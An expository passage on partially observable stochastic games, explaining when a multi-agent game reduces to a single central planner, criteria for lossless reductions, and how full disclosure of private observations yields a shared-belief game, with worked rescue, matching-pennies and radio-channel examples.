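# When a partially observable game with several agents reduces to a single planner, and what disclosing private information changes

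## The game, the planner, and what it means for one to reduce to the other

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in a world that none of them fully sees. Each agent receives observations that the others lack, and what happens next depends on all of their actions. Poker fits the model, and so does a team of robots whose radio link is too slow to share everything they sense. Game theorists, control theorists and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning all study it, often under different names.

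These games are hard because an agent cannot judge its options without some idea of what the others know and how they will act on it. A common remedy is to imagine a central planner who sees only public information and gives each agent a rule for acting on its private information. Because the planner is the only decision-maker, its problem can be solved by dynamic programming, which starts at the last stage and works backwards. Whether the planner's solutions also solve the agents' game depends on whether the agents want the same thing and on what it means for the two problems to have the same solutions.

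### The game and its vocabulary

A POSG begins in a hidden state $s$, and every agent knows the distribution $b_0$ from which that state comes. At each stage all agents choose their actions at once. The state then moves to $s'$, each agent $i$ receives a private observation $z_i$, and everybody receives a public observation $w$. One function gives the probability of every such outcome:

$$p(s', z_1, \ldots, z_n, w \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n).$$

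Agent $i$ earns a reward $r_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ at each stage and tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for the two-player version. If all agents have the same reward function, the POSG is a common-payoff game, which the planning literature calls a decentralised POMDP and control theorists call a team problem. If there are two agents and one's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. All other games have mixed interests.

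*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, by Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, uses "public" in a stricter sense than "known to everyone". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Working out what is common knowledge can take a lot of reasoning, but information is public only when the way it arrived makes its common knowledge obvious, as when a player lays a card face up on the table. If two friends each know that one would gladly fetch the other from the airport but have never talked about it, that fact is not public, and the traveller should probably take a taxi. Kovařík and colleagues build the split between private and public observations into the model because it cannot always be recovered afterwards. They also point out that an agent may not know its own reward unless its observations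 reveal it. This matters because a visible reward can leak information about the hidden state or about what the other agents did.

An agent's private history consists of its own actions and private observations so far. The public history is the sequence of public observations so far. A decision rule assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each private history an agent might have at a given stage. Which rule applies may depend on the public history. A joint policy gives every agent a decision rule for every stage, so together with the probabilities above, it determines each agent's expected payoff.

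*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a rescue problem small enough to work through by hand. There are two doors, left and right, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either one. Each of two rescuers gets a signal about the victim's position that the other can't see. Each signal is correct with probability 0.8, and the two are independent given the victim's position. Each rescuer must then enter a door without talking to the other. If both enter the victim's door, they score 10. If both enter the other door, they score −10. If they split up, they score $p$, whose value is left open.

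In the terms above, this is a common-payoff game with two states, one stage and no public observation. Each rescuer's private history is a single signal. Without randomising, each rescuer has four decision rules: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, or always go right. The signals disagree 32% of the time and are both wrong 4% of the time, so even together they do not determine where the victim is.

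### One agent: from a history to a belief

With only one agent, partial observability is a much tamer problem. Suppose a single rescuer receives both signals and both point left. After one signal the probability that the victim is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.8. After two it is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.941.$$

Once the rescuer has this number, the rescuer no longer needs the signals. An agent's belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything the agent has done and seen. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b^{a,o}$, so the agent doesn't need to keep its history.

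That makes dynamic programming possible. Let $V_t(b)$ be the best expected payoff from stage $t$ onwards when the belief is $b$, and let $r(b,a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under that belief. Then

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b^{a,o}) \Big].$$

The agent solves the last stage for every belief, uses that solution to solve the stage before, and works back to the first stage. Garrido-Merchán traces this result to Åström's work of 1965. Solving a stage for every belief is hard because there are infinitely many beliefs, even with only two states. Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973 that, over a finite number of stages, $V_t$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so an algorithm only has to compute those functions.

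Adding the second rescuer back breaks the construction. A rescuer who hears "left" believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left. This belief is not enough to choose a door, because the score also depends on what the partner does. The partner also heard "left" with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A rescuer who goes left will therefore be joined with probability 0.68 if the partner follows its signal, and never if the partner always goes right. The belief about the victim is 0.8 in both cases. The rescuer also needs beliefs about the partner's private history and decision rule, but a belief state covers only the world.

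### What counts as a solution

A single agent looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff. Games with several agents have several solution concepts, all of which build on the best response. An agent's best response is a policy that gives it the highest expected payoff when the other agents' policies are fixed.

In a common-payoff game, the goal is usually an optimal joint policy, one that earns the group at least as much as any other. A Nash equilibrium, which is defined for any rewards, is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoff, called the value of the game. It is the most the maximising player can guarantee against any opponent, and the least the minimising player can hold it to. The exploitability of a policy is how much it loses, relative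 to that value, against a best response.

The leader-follower or Stackelberg equilibrium applies when one agent commits to a policy and announces it, and the other then responds. In the "strong" version, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines it, the leader picks the commitment that pays it the most, on the assumption that a follower with several best responses chooses the one the leader prefers. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, describe this as a kind of Nash equilibrium. In general it is not one. A small game in Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, is enough to see why (the leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first):

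| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays U because it is better in both columns. The follower replies with L, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip between U and D, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. It breaks the tie in favour of R, and the leader expects 2.5. The leader gains from this commitment only because it cannot take it back. Against R it would earn 3 by playing U for certain, so the coin flip is not a best response and this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

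Optimal joint policies and equilibria also come apart, even when nobody's interests conflict. Every optimal joint policy of a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium: if one agent could gain by changing alone, the group would gain as well, and the policy would not have been optimal. Garrido-Merchán shows that the reverse fails with a game in which both agents receive the number in the cell, where $K$ and $c$ are positive:

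| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | −*c* |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | −*c* | *K* |

If both play 0, either agent loses $c$ by switching alone, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. Its payoff is 0, while the payoff of (1, 1) is $K$, which can be arbitrarily large. The agents can be stuck in the bad equilibrium even though they want the same thing.

A planner who maximises the shared payoff will choose (1, 1) and never (0, 0). The planner's solution therefore identifies the best the team can do, but it leaves out half of the pure-action equilibria where independent agents may end up.

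### Three tests for a reduction

A reduction replaces the original game with one that is easier to solve. Escudie and colleagues call a reduction "lossless" if it meets three conditions. The first, value preservation, requires every joint policy to earn the same expected payoff in both games. The second, equilibrium correspondence, requires equilibria of the reduced game to give equilibria of the original, and the reverse. The third is that the reduced game must not give an agent information it would lack in the original, or prevent it from making distinctions it could make there.

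Matching pennies shows how a reduction can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Two agents each choose heads or tails in secret. Agent 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the value is 0. In a modified game, agent 1 must announce its decision rule before agent 2 chooses. This reveals the probabilities agent 1 uses but not its actual choice.

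Value preservation holds. If agent 1 plays heads with probability $x$ and agent 2 with probability $y$, agent 1's expected payoff is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ with or without the announcement. The value of the game is also still 0, because agent 1 can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0 by announcing an even mix.

An equilibrium of the modified game need not be an equilibrium of the original game. When agent 1 mixes evenly between heads and tails, every reply earns agent 2 the same, so the modified game has an equilibrium in which agent 2 always plays heads. In the original game, an opponent who also plays heads beats that policy every time, so its exploitability is 1, the most that anyone can lose in this game. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) calls this the non-correspondence problem and attributes it to the requirement that players who act early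 reveal their decision rules to players who act later.

The information test fails for the same reason. Agent 2 can condition its choice on agent 1's rule in the modified game, but it never sees that rule in the original.

The example also shows how the tests depend on each other. Cunha and colleagues prove that the planner's version of a POSG preserves value, and infer that Nash equilibria carry over. The inference is sound if each agent has the same policies in both games. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can get a higher payoff by deviating from it, so games with the same payoffs and the same possible deviations have the same equilibria. In the announced version of matching pennies, the payoffs match but the deviations do not, because agent 2 gains policies that choose an action based on the announced rule. A correct value is therefore weak evidence that a reduction is safe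 to use. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) makes a similar observation about the planner's state variable, which gives the correct equation for the value of a zero-sum game although neither player observes it.

### Where the tests come from, and how strict they are

Escudie and colleagues credit their criteria to Sanjari, Basar and Yuksel (2023), *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, though the credit is loose. Sanjari and colleagues study when equilibria remain equilibria after a static reduction, which turns a game where early actions influence later observations into one where they do not. The answer depends on how the reduction matches policies in one game with policies in the other.

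Policy-independent static reductions change the game's probabilities and costs but leave every agent's policy as it is. Sanjari and colleagues prove that, under these reductions, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the reduced game. Policy-dependent reductions also rewrite an agent's policy using the policies of agents that acted earlier, and an equilibrium of either game may then not correspond to an equilibrium of the other.

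One of their counterexamples needs only a line of algebra. Two agents want to minimise a shared cost, the expected value of

$$(u_1 - u_2 + \omega)^2 - \alpha u_1^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their actions, $\omega$ is random noise and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. In the original game agent 2 observes $\omega + u_1$. In the reduced game it observes $\omega$ alone. As long as agent 2 knows how agent 1 chooses $u_1$, it can compute either quantity from the other, so the two games give it equivalent information.

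In the reduced game, $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = \omega$ form an equilibrium. With agent 2's rule held fixed, agent 1's cost is $(1-\alpha)u_1^2$, which is lowest at zero. In the original game, agent 2's matching policy is to set $u_2$ equal to its observation, $\omega + u_1$. While agent 1 plays 0, the actions and the cost are the same as in the reduced game. But if agent 1 moves away from 0, agent 2's action shifts by the same amount, so the squared term stays at zero and the cost becomes $-\alpha u_1^2$, which falls without limit. The matching policies are therefore not an equilibrium of the original game, because a change by agent 1 alone there amounts to a change by both agents in the reduced game.

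This counterexample shows that the three tests don't always hold together, even in a common-payoff game. Matching policies give the same payoffs in both games and the information is equivalent, yet the equilibrium is lost. Sanjari and colleagues also show that, for teams under the same kind of reduction, a joint policy is globally optimal in one game exactly when its counterpart is optimal in the other, provided the later agent can undo the effect of earlier actions on its observation. A reduction of a common-payoff game can therefore be reliable for finding optima but unreliable for finding equilibria.

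Definitions differ on how strictly the equilibria of the two games must correspond. In their introduction, Escudie and colleagues require a bijection, a one-to-one pairing of the equilibria, but their formal definition requires only that each equilibrium of one game induce an equilibrium of the other. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) restates the criteria with a surjective mapping, which gives every equilibrium of one game at least one counterpart in the other, and possibly several.

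The one-to-one version seems stricter than necessary. Sanjari and colleagues show that when agents can also see earlier actions, the same behaviour can be described by several policies, and an equilibrium that was unique may no longer be. A one-to-one correspondence would then fail only because of how policies are described, with no difference in how anyone plays. To solve the original game, it is enough that equilibria translate in both directions. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) proves a correspondence of this kind between a game with private information and one in which each agent has a virtual counterpart who picks decision rules using only the common history. That reformulation keeps one decision-maker per agent. Merging them into a single planner needs a separate argument when the agents' interests are opposed or mixed.

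## Full disclosure at every stage

Cunha and colleagues write that the planner's view and the agents' view "can yield similar solutions under mild conditions". For example, they say the two views are equivalent if the agents disclose all their confidential information at every stage. They do not prove this, but it is easy to check once "all" and "at every stage" have a precise meaning.

Full disclosure at every stage is a stronger condition than it sounds. Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, call the communication it requires prohibitively frequent and large-scale for teams of robots. Disclosure also changes the game by giving each agent new policies, since it can now act on what the others observed. The equivalence is therefore between two descriptions of the game with disclosure, and a solution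 of that game may be impossible to carry out in the original one.

### What the agents disclose, and when

Control theorists call this arrangement complete information sharing. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) defines it as a system in which every controller has access to the past observations and actions of all the others. In a POSG, after the state transitions, each agent $i$ receives its private observation $z_i$ and the public observation $w$. Each agent then announces $z_i$ and the action it has just taken. All agents must make these announcements before any of them chooses its next action. An agent that sees its own reward must announce that too, because the reward is an observation.

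Under full disclosure, the agents share their private information, but they don't announce their upcoming actions or the probabilities of those actions. Matching pennies already satisfies full disclosure because neither agent has any private information when it chooses. The modified version above goes beyond full disclosure by making agent 1 reveal its decision rule first.

Agents have to announce their actions as well as their observations. Suppose agent 1's policy is to open a valve with probability 0.3, and agent 2 cannot see the valve. If agent 2 knows this policy, it assigns probability 0.3 to the valve being open. If agent 1 secretly switched to opening the valve every time, agent 2's belief would be wrong. If agent 1 has to announce what it did, agent 2 knows whether the valve is open without needing to know the policy.

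The announcements must also reach everyone intact and on time. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) assumes communication without noise, costs or delays. If a message can get lost, the sender may know something that the receiver does not.

A delay of one stage has a similar effect. Suppose each rescuer gets a new signal every day for two days while the victim stays put, and each report takes a day to reach the other rescuer. On the second day, both rescuers know both of the first day's signals. If those signals disagreed, they cancel out, and each rescuer again assigns probability 0.5 to the victim being on the left. But each has also received a new signal that the other has not heard. If the new signals disagree as well, one rescuer puts the probability at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Each rescuer has two possible private histories and four decision rules, as in the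 game with no disclosure.

Removing the delay in only one direction is not enough for full disclosure. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) includes a case in which controller 2 receives controller 1's observations immediately, while controller 1 receives controller 2's one step late. Both see all past actions. Controller 1 then has no private information, but controller 2's latest observation is still private.

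### From private histories to a shared belief

Under full disclosure, nobody has a private history left when the time comes to act. All agents began with the same distribution $b_0$ and have since learned the same things, so Bayes' rule gives them all the same belief $b$ about the hidden state. Let $a$ be the joint action, consisting of one action per agent, and let $o = (z_1, \ldots, z_n, w)$ be everything the agents learn after taking it. The new belief is

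$$b^{a,o}(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\, p(s', o \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_s b(s)\, p(s'', o \mid s, a)}.$$

This is the single-agent update, with joint actions and joint observations in place of individual ones. The full formula also includes, in both the numerator and the denominator, the probability that the agents' decision rules gave to $a$. The agents had no private information to base their choices on, so this probability is the same for every hidden state and cancels out.

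The shared belief therefore depends on what the agents did and observed, not on their policies. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, point out that the same is true of games with public signals. They contrast these with repeated games where players have different information, and a player needs to know another's strategy to work out what its actions reveal. With full disclosure, an agent that departs from its policy cannot mislead the others about the state.

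The agents' beliefs can still differ if they are only approximate. Shimron and Indelman note that nonparametric beliefs may differ even when they are based on the same data. This could happen, for instance, if each agent represented its belief with its own random sample of possible states.

The agents' choices also become simpler because the only private history left is the empty one, so a decision rule is an action or a probability distribution over actions. A rescuer who previously had to choose among four rules now hears both signals and chooses between two doors.

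The belief $b$ can serve as the state of a new game. Every agent knows $b$, and $b$ and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next belief. Agent $i$'s expected reward is $r_i(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r_i(s,a)$. This new game is a stochastic game, a model Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, all players see the current state and their actions influence the next one.

Let $V_{i,t+1}(b)$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff from stage $t+1$ onwards. At stage $t$, the agents are in effect playing a one-stage game in which the joint action $a$ is worth

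$$Q_{i,t}(b,a) = r_i(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{i,t+1}(b^{a,o})$$

to agent $i$. Dynamic programming solves this one-stage game for every belief and takes the solution's payoffs as $V_{i,t}(b)$. What it means to solve the one-stage game depends on whether the agents' interests agree.

### When the agents share a payoff

In a common-payoff game, $Q_{i,t}$ is the same for every agent, so solving the one-stage game means picking the best joint action:

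$$V_t(b) = \max_a Q_t(b,a).$$

This is the recursion for a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) uses this reduction for teams that can communicate without penalty. The single agent's policy specifies a joint action for every history of joint observations, and it is much easier to compute than a policy for agents who cannot communicate.

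Sometimes the agents' pooled observations reveal the state even though no single agent's do. For example, one robot might detect a target's row in a grid while another detects its column. With full disclosure, such a team faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees the state and needs no belief about it.

The rescuers' signals are too noisy for that, but the pooled problem takes only a few lines. If the signals agree, the belief that the victim is behind the door they indicate is 0.941, as for the single rescuer, and both rescuers should enter it. This earns 10 if both signals are right, which has probability 0.64, and −10 if both are wrong, which has probability 0.04. The signals disagree with probability 0.32, and the belief is then 0.5. In that case the rescuers expect 0 if they enter either door together and $p$ if they split up. If $p$ is zero or negative,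 they should stay together, and their expected score is

$$0.64 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 + 0.32 \times 0 = 6.0.$$

If $p$ is positive, they should split up whenever the signals disagree, which raises the expected score to $6 + 0.32p$. When the signals agree, entering the indicated door together has an expected score of about 8.8, so once $p$ exceeds that, they should split up every time.

Garrido-Merchán also arrives at 6.0, for a planner who sees both signals and breaks the tie arbitrarily. Any tie-break works when one planner directs both rescuers, but rescuers who act separately must break the tie the same way. If each tosses a coin when the signals disagree, they split up in half of those cases, and the expected score becomes $6 + 0.16p$. With $p = -20$ that is 2.8, even though the rescuers have the same information and want the same thing. A rule such as "go left if the signals disagree"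 restores the score to 6.0. Garrido-Merchán notes elsewhere that when several joint actions are optimal, agents who choose separately need a shared convention or a shared source of randomness.

Ties are not the only problem. Full disclosure does not stop a team from getting stuck in a bad equilibrium either. In another of Garrido-Merchán's common-payoff games, there is nothing left to disclose:

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
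|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner chooses (0, 0) and earns 10, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) are also equilibria. Suppose two agents learn by trial and error, and each starts with a partner who acts at random. Action 0 then earns −3.33 on average, action 1 earns −4.67 and action 2 earns 1.33. Both agents come to prefer action 2 and end up with 4.

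Conversely, agents may coordinate perfectly without having pooled what they know, and so agree on the wrong joint action. In an example from Shimron and Indelman, two agents are looking for fires. Each has checked its own cell, is almost certain that it is empty, and has not told the other. Each is unsure about the other's cell, so both conclude that the best plan is to swap places. Had they pooled their observations, both would have preferred to inspect a third cell that neither had checked.

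### When the agents' interests are opposed

In a zero-sum game, one agent wants to maximise $Q_t$ and the other to minimise it. Both may need to randomise, so the maximum over joint actions gives way to the value of a matrix game:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \sum_{a_1, a_2} \pi_1(a_1)\, \pi_2(a_2)\, Q_t(b, a_1, a_2).$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two agents' probability distributions over actions. Each agent chooses its distribution without seeing the other's. By the minimax theorem, reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum gives the same value.

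A game from Garrido-Merchán shows how the recursion works when both agents see the state. Two states alternate whatever the agents do, and the discount factor is 0.9. In state 0 the agents play matching pennies, which is worth 0. In state 1 agent 1 receives 0 or 3 from its first action and 2 or −1 from its second, depending on agent 2's choice. That matrix is worth 1, because agent 1 can guarantee an average of 1 by mixing its actions equally. For a game that goes on indefinitely, the recursion becomes

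$$V(0) = 0 + 0.9\,V(1), \qquad V(1) = 1 + 0.9\,V(0),$$

so $V(0) \approx 4.74$ and $V(1) \approx 5.26$. The only change from the single-agent method is that each step solves a matrix game instead of taking a maximum.

Novikov (2024) sets out the standard equivalence for hidden states in *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*. Two players see each other's past actions and a public signal about the state, but not the state itself. Novikov constructs a second game whose state is the players' shared belief, with expected payoffs and Bayesian updates like those above. The two games have the same value for every initial distribution.

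Novikov assumes that the state determines the signal, whereas disclosed observations are usually noisy. The result still applies, because one can treat the latest observations as part of the state. The signal then reveals only that part.

The method requires the players to share a belief. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) describes games of symmetric information as a separate, extensively studied class, and notes that the methods used for them do not directly apply when players have different information.

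### When interests are mixed

Full disclosure gives all agents the same information but doesn't align their interests. When those interests are mixed, the shared-belief game still has several decision-makers, and there may be no single best way to solve the one-stage game.

One state in an example by Renault and Ziliotto has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
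| **B** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

When played once, this game has an equilibrium at (T, L), which player 1 prefers, and another at (B, R), which player 2 prefers. Even if the players share all their information, that does not determine which equilibrium they will play. A dynamic programme must use the payoffs from one equilibrium in the next step of the recursion, so it needs a selection rule that all the agents accept. Garrido-Merchán adds that even with such a rule, repeating the step may not converge, although it does for common-payoff and zero-sum games.

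Renault and Ziliotto call their model a hidden stochastic game. At each stage, the players see a public signal about the hidden state, choose actions simultaneously, and then see each other's actions. With only one player, the model is a POMDP. In one of their examples, two firms extract a natural resource and share the same uncertainty about how much is left.

Every strategy in a hidden stochastic game corresponds to an equivalent strategy in the shared-belief game, and vice versa, so the two games have the same equilibrium payoffs. This equivalence is stronger than Novikov's result, which covers only the value of a zero-sum game. The reduction therefore passes all three tests from the previous section, since the payoffs, the information and the possible deviations are the same in both games.

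For this to work, the players of the shared-belief game must see the public signals as well as the belief. Once the players have updated, the signal contains no further information about the state. But two different signals can lead to the same belief, and the players might use them like a coin toss, playing (T, L) after one and (B, R) after the other. Removing that option by keeping only the belief doesn't change the value of a zero-sum game, but it can eliminate equilibria when interests are mixed.

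For any fixed discount factor, the shared-belief game also has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's action, or mix of actions, depends only on the current belief. There may be many other equilibria in which the players also respond to past behaviour.

### What can still go wrong over long horizons

The equivalence holds for each discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. To compare payoffs as the players become more patient and $\gamma$ approaches 1, Renault and Ziliotto scale them to a weighted average of the stage payoffs.

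Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value of a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if the players see the state. If the state is hidden, the value may not converge, even when the players have the same information throughout. Ziliotto constructed such a game, with payoffs between 0 and 1, whose value oscillates between 1/2 and 5/9.

A game that Novikov analyses helps to explain why. Player 1 loses 1 per stage in the first of its two halves and wins 1 per stage in the second, so player 1 wants to leave the first half by quitting. Quitting takes player 1 to the second half if the hidden state is good, but traps player 1 in the first half forever if the state is bad.

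Player 1 can wait to become more confident. If player 2 plays optimally, each stage of waiting is equally likely to halve the probability of the bad state or return it to 1. The available levels of risk are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Reaching a risk of $2^{-n}$ requires $n$ halvings in a row, which takes $2^{n+1} - 2$ stages on average. Player 2 faces the same kind of problem in the other half, except that each stage of waiting has a 1/3 probability of dividing the risk by three.

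A more patient player can wait for a lower risk, but the ideal level usually falls between two available levels. How much each player loses as a result depends on the exact discount factor. Because one player's risk falls by halves and the other's by thirds, the relative advantage keeps shifting as the players become more patient, and the value never converges.

Novikov's main result fits this explanation. If the stages are very short, waiting changes the belief only slightly, so a player can stop close to the ideal level. Novikov proves that the value of this game does converge if the stage length first shrinks to zero and the players then become more patient.

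Renault and Ziliotto construct a more extreme case with mixed interests, a symmetric two-player game with 13 states, four actions for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The players even know the initial state and, at every stage, their current payoff function. For some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35, while for others, also arbitrarily close to 1, both lie between 0.65 and 0.75. The gap remains if the payoffs change slightly or if the players can communicate through a mediator.

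Renault and Ziliotto also give examples in which the players see the state and the set of equilibrium payoffs still fails to converge. But in games with finitely many visible states and actions, the payoffs of stationary equilibria always converge, which gives at least one sensible prediction for very patient players. In the 13-state game, stationary equilibrium payoffs also jump between the two ranges. The solution of the shared-belief game for one discount factor may therefore be a poor guide to how slightly more patient players would fare.

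## Planning with public information only: choosing rules instead of actions

Without full disclosure, the agents no longer share a belief, so the dynamic programme of the previous section has no common state. The central planner restores a common state by using only public information. Good actions depend on private information the planner doesn't have, so it chooses decision rules instead of actions.

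### Why a belief about the world is not enough

As the rescuer example showed, an agent cannot choose an action from its belief about the world alone, because the score also depends on its partner's rule. If splitting up scores −2 ($p = -2$), a rescuer who hears "left" and goes left can expect 5.36 if the partner follows its own signal, 6 if the partner always goes left, and −2 if the partner always goes right. The private history "heard left" therefore has a definite value only once the partner's rule is fixed. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, give this as the reason why agents in a team cannot apply dynamic programming directly to their private knowledge.

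The problem gets worse with more stages, because an agent then needs a belief about everything its partner has observed and done. The partner needs a similar belief about the agent, and the agent has to account for that belief to predict what the partner will do. Garrido-Merchán points out that this leads to an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalised in 2005, and that in general no finite summary can replace it.

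Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out a second difficulty in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Agents with different information form different beliefs and make different predictions, so a joint plan cannot be based on their private beliefs.

In what control theorists call the person-by-person approach, each agent in turn switches to its best response while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Each step is an ordinary single-agent problem. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy, but this equilibrium may be much worse than the best the team can do.

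*Decentralized stochastic control* derives the form that a single dynamic programme for the whole team must take. Every agent must be able to use the programme, so its state can depend only on what all of them know. But if the agents chose their actions from that state alone, they would ignore their private information. Each step must therefore choose a function for each agent that maps its private information to an action.

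### Building the planner

The construction first divides what the agents know into a public history and one private history per agent. A fact belongs in the public history only if every agent knows it now and at every later stage. The planner uses the public history to pick a decision rule for each agent. Each agent then applies its rule to its own private history to choose an action. After the next public observation, the planner picks new rules.

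Nayyar and colleagues show the benefit with an example that also works for the rescuers. Suppose both rescuers also hear a public radio report that takes one of two values. Each rescuer may then face four combinations of report and signal, so it has $2^4 = 16$ ways to assign a door to each combination, and the pair has $16 \times 16 = 256$. A planner who has heard the report only needs to give each rescuer a rule that maps its signal to a door. Each rescuer has four such rules, so the planner compares $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs for each report, or 32 in total. It can treat the two reports separately because the overall expected score is a weighted average of the expected scores after each report.

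*Decentralized stochastic control* applies the method to two devices that share a radio channel. Each device has a buffer that is either empty or holds one packet, and only that device observes which. Both devices observe who transmitted at the previous stage and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device does not transmit. Packets arrive at the two devices independently, so each device can ignore its buffer's past contents without loss. Its private history then reduces to one bit, whether it has a packet now. A device without a packet has nothing to send, so the planner's rule for each device is also one bit, which determines whether the device transmits when it has a packet.

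The planner chooses without knowing what is in either device's buffer. In the solved examples, it usually gives the turn to the device that is more likely to have a packet. When each transmission subtracts 0.4 from the reward and each success adds 1, both devices stay silent for two stages after finding the channel busy. When each transmission subtracts only 0.1, the planner sometimes lets both devices transmit, because one of them probably has an empty buffer.

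### The plan-time game and why it preserves payoffs

Cunha and colleagues turn this construction into a game that covers any rewards. Let $\delta_t$ stand for the decision rules of all agents at stage $t$, and let $w_t$ be the public observation that arrives just before that stage. The planner's information at stage $t$ is the plan-time history

$$y_t = (b_0, \delta_0, \ldots, \delta_{t-1}, w_1, \ldots, w_t),$$

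which contains the initial belief, all past decision rules and all public observations.

The planner has to keep the past rules because they determine what a public observation means. Suppose everyone sees the first rescuer walk to the left door. If its rule was to follow its signal, the probability that the victim is on the left rises to 0.8. If its rule was always to go left, the probability stays at 0.5, and if its rule was to do the opposite of its signal, the probability falls to 0.2.

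The plan-time history is the state of what Cunha and colleagues call a plan-time Markov game. A move in this game is a choice of $\delta_t$. The next public observation $w_{t+1}$ then occurs with the probability that the original game implies, and the new state is the old one with $\delta_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ added. Agent $i$'s reward is its average reward over everything the planner cannot see:

$$\rho_i(y_t, \delta_t) = \sum_{s,h} \Pr(s, h \mid y_t) \sum_a \delta_t(a \mid h)\, r_i(s, a).$$

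Here $h$ lists the private histories of all agents, and $\delta_t(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the rules produce the joint action $a$ given those histories.

Every joint policy earns the same in both games. To see this, fix a joint policy. Both games generate public observations with the same probabilities, so each plan-time history is equally likely in both. By definition, $\rho_i(y_t, \delta_t)$ is the expected value of $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ given $y_t$ and $\delta_t$. Averaging this conditional expectation over all plan-time histories gives the ordinary expectation, so over $T$ stages

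$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \rho_i(y_t, \delta_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_i(s_t, a_t) \mid y_t, \delta_t]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is agent $i$'s payoff in the plan-time game and the right side is its payoff in the original game. The argument doesn't require the agents to have the same rewards or to disclose anything.

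The proof compares joint policies whose rules depend only on public observations and private histories. Players in an ordinary Markov game see the state and can react to it. In the plan-time game, seeing the state would let an agent react to the others' past rules, which it may not know in the original game. Cunha and colleagues rule this out and warn against interpreting the plan-time game apart from the original. The warning matters most when the agents' interests are opposed, because the planner's equilibria may then not be equilibria of the original game.

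### The coordinator theorem

For teams, Nayyar and colleagues had already proved a stronger result. They call the planner a coordinator and its decision rules prescriptions, and their model, partial history sharing, makes these assumptions:

- The states, observations and actions come from finite sets. The agents act for a fixed number of stages and want to minimise the same expected total cost, which at each stage depends on the state and the joint action.
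- The initial state, the noise in the state's transitions and the noise in each agent's observations are all independent of one another, and their distributions are known.
- When an agent acts, it has its latest private observation, a local memory containing some of its own past observations and actions, and a shared memory that all agents can read.
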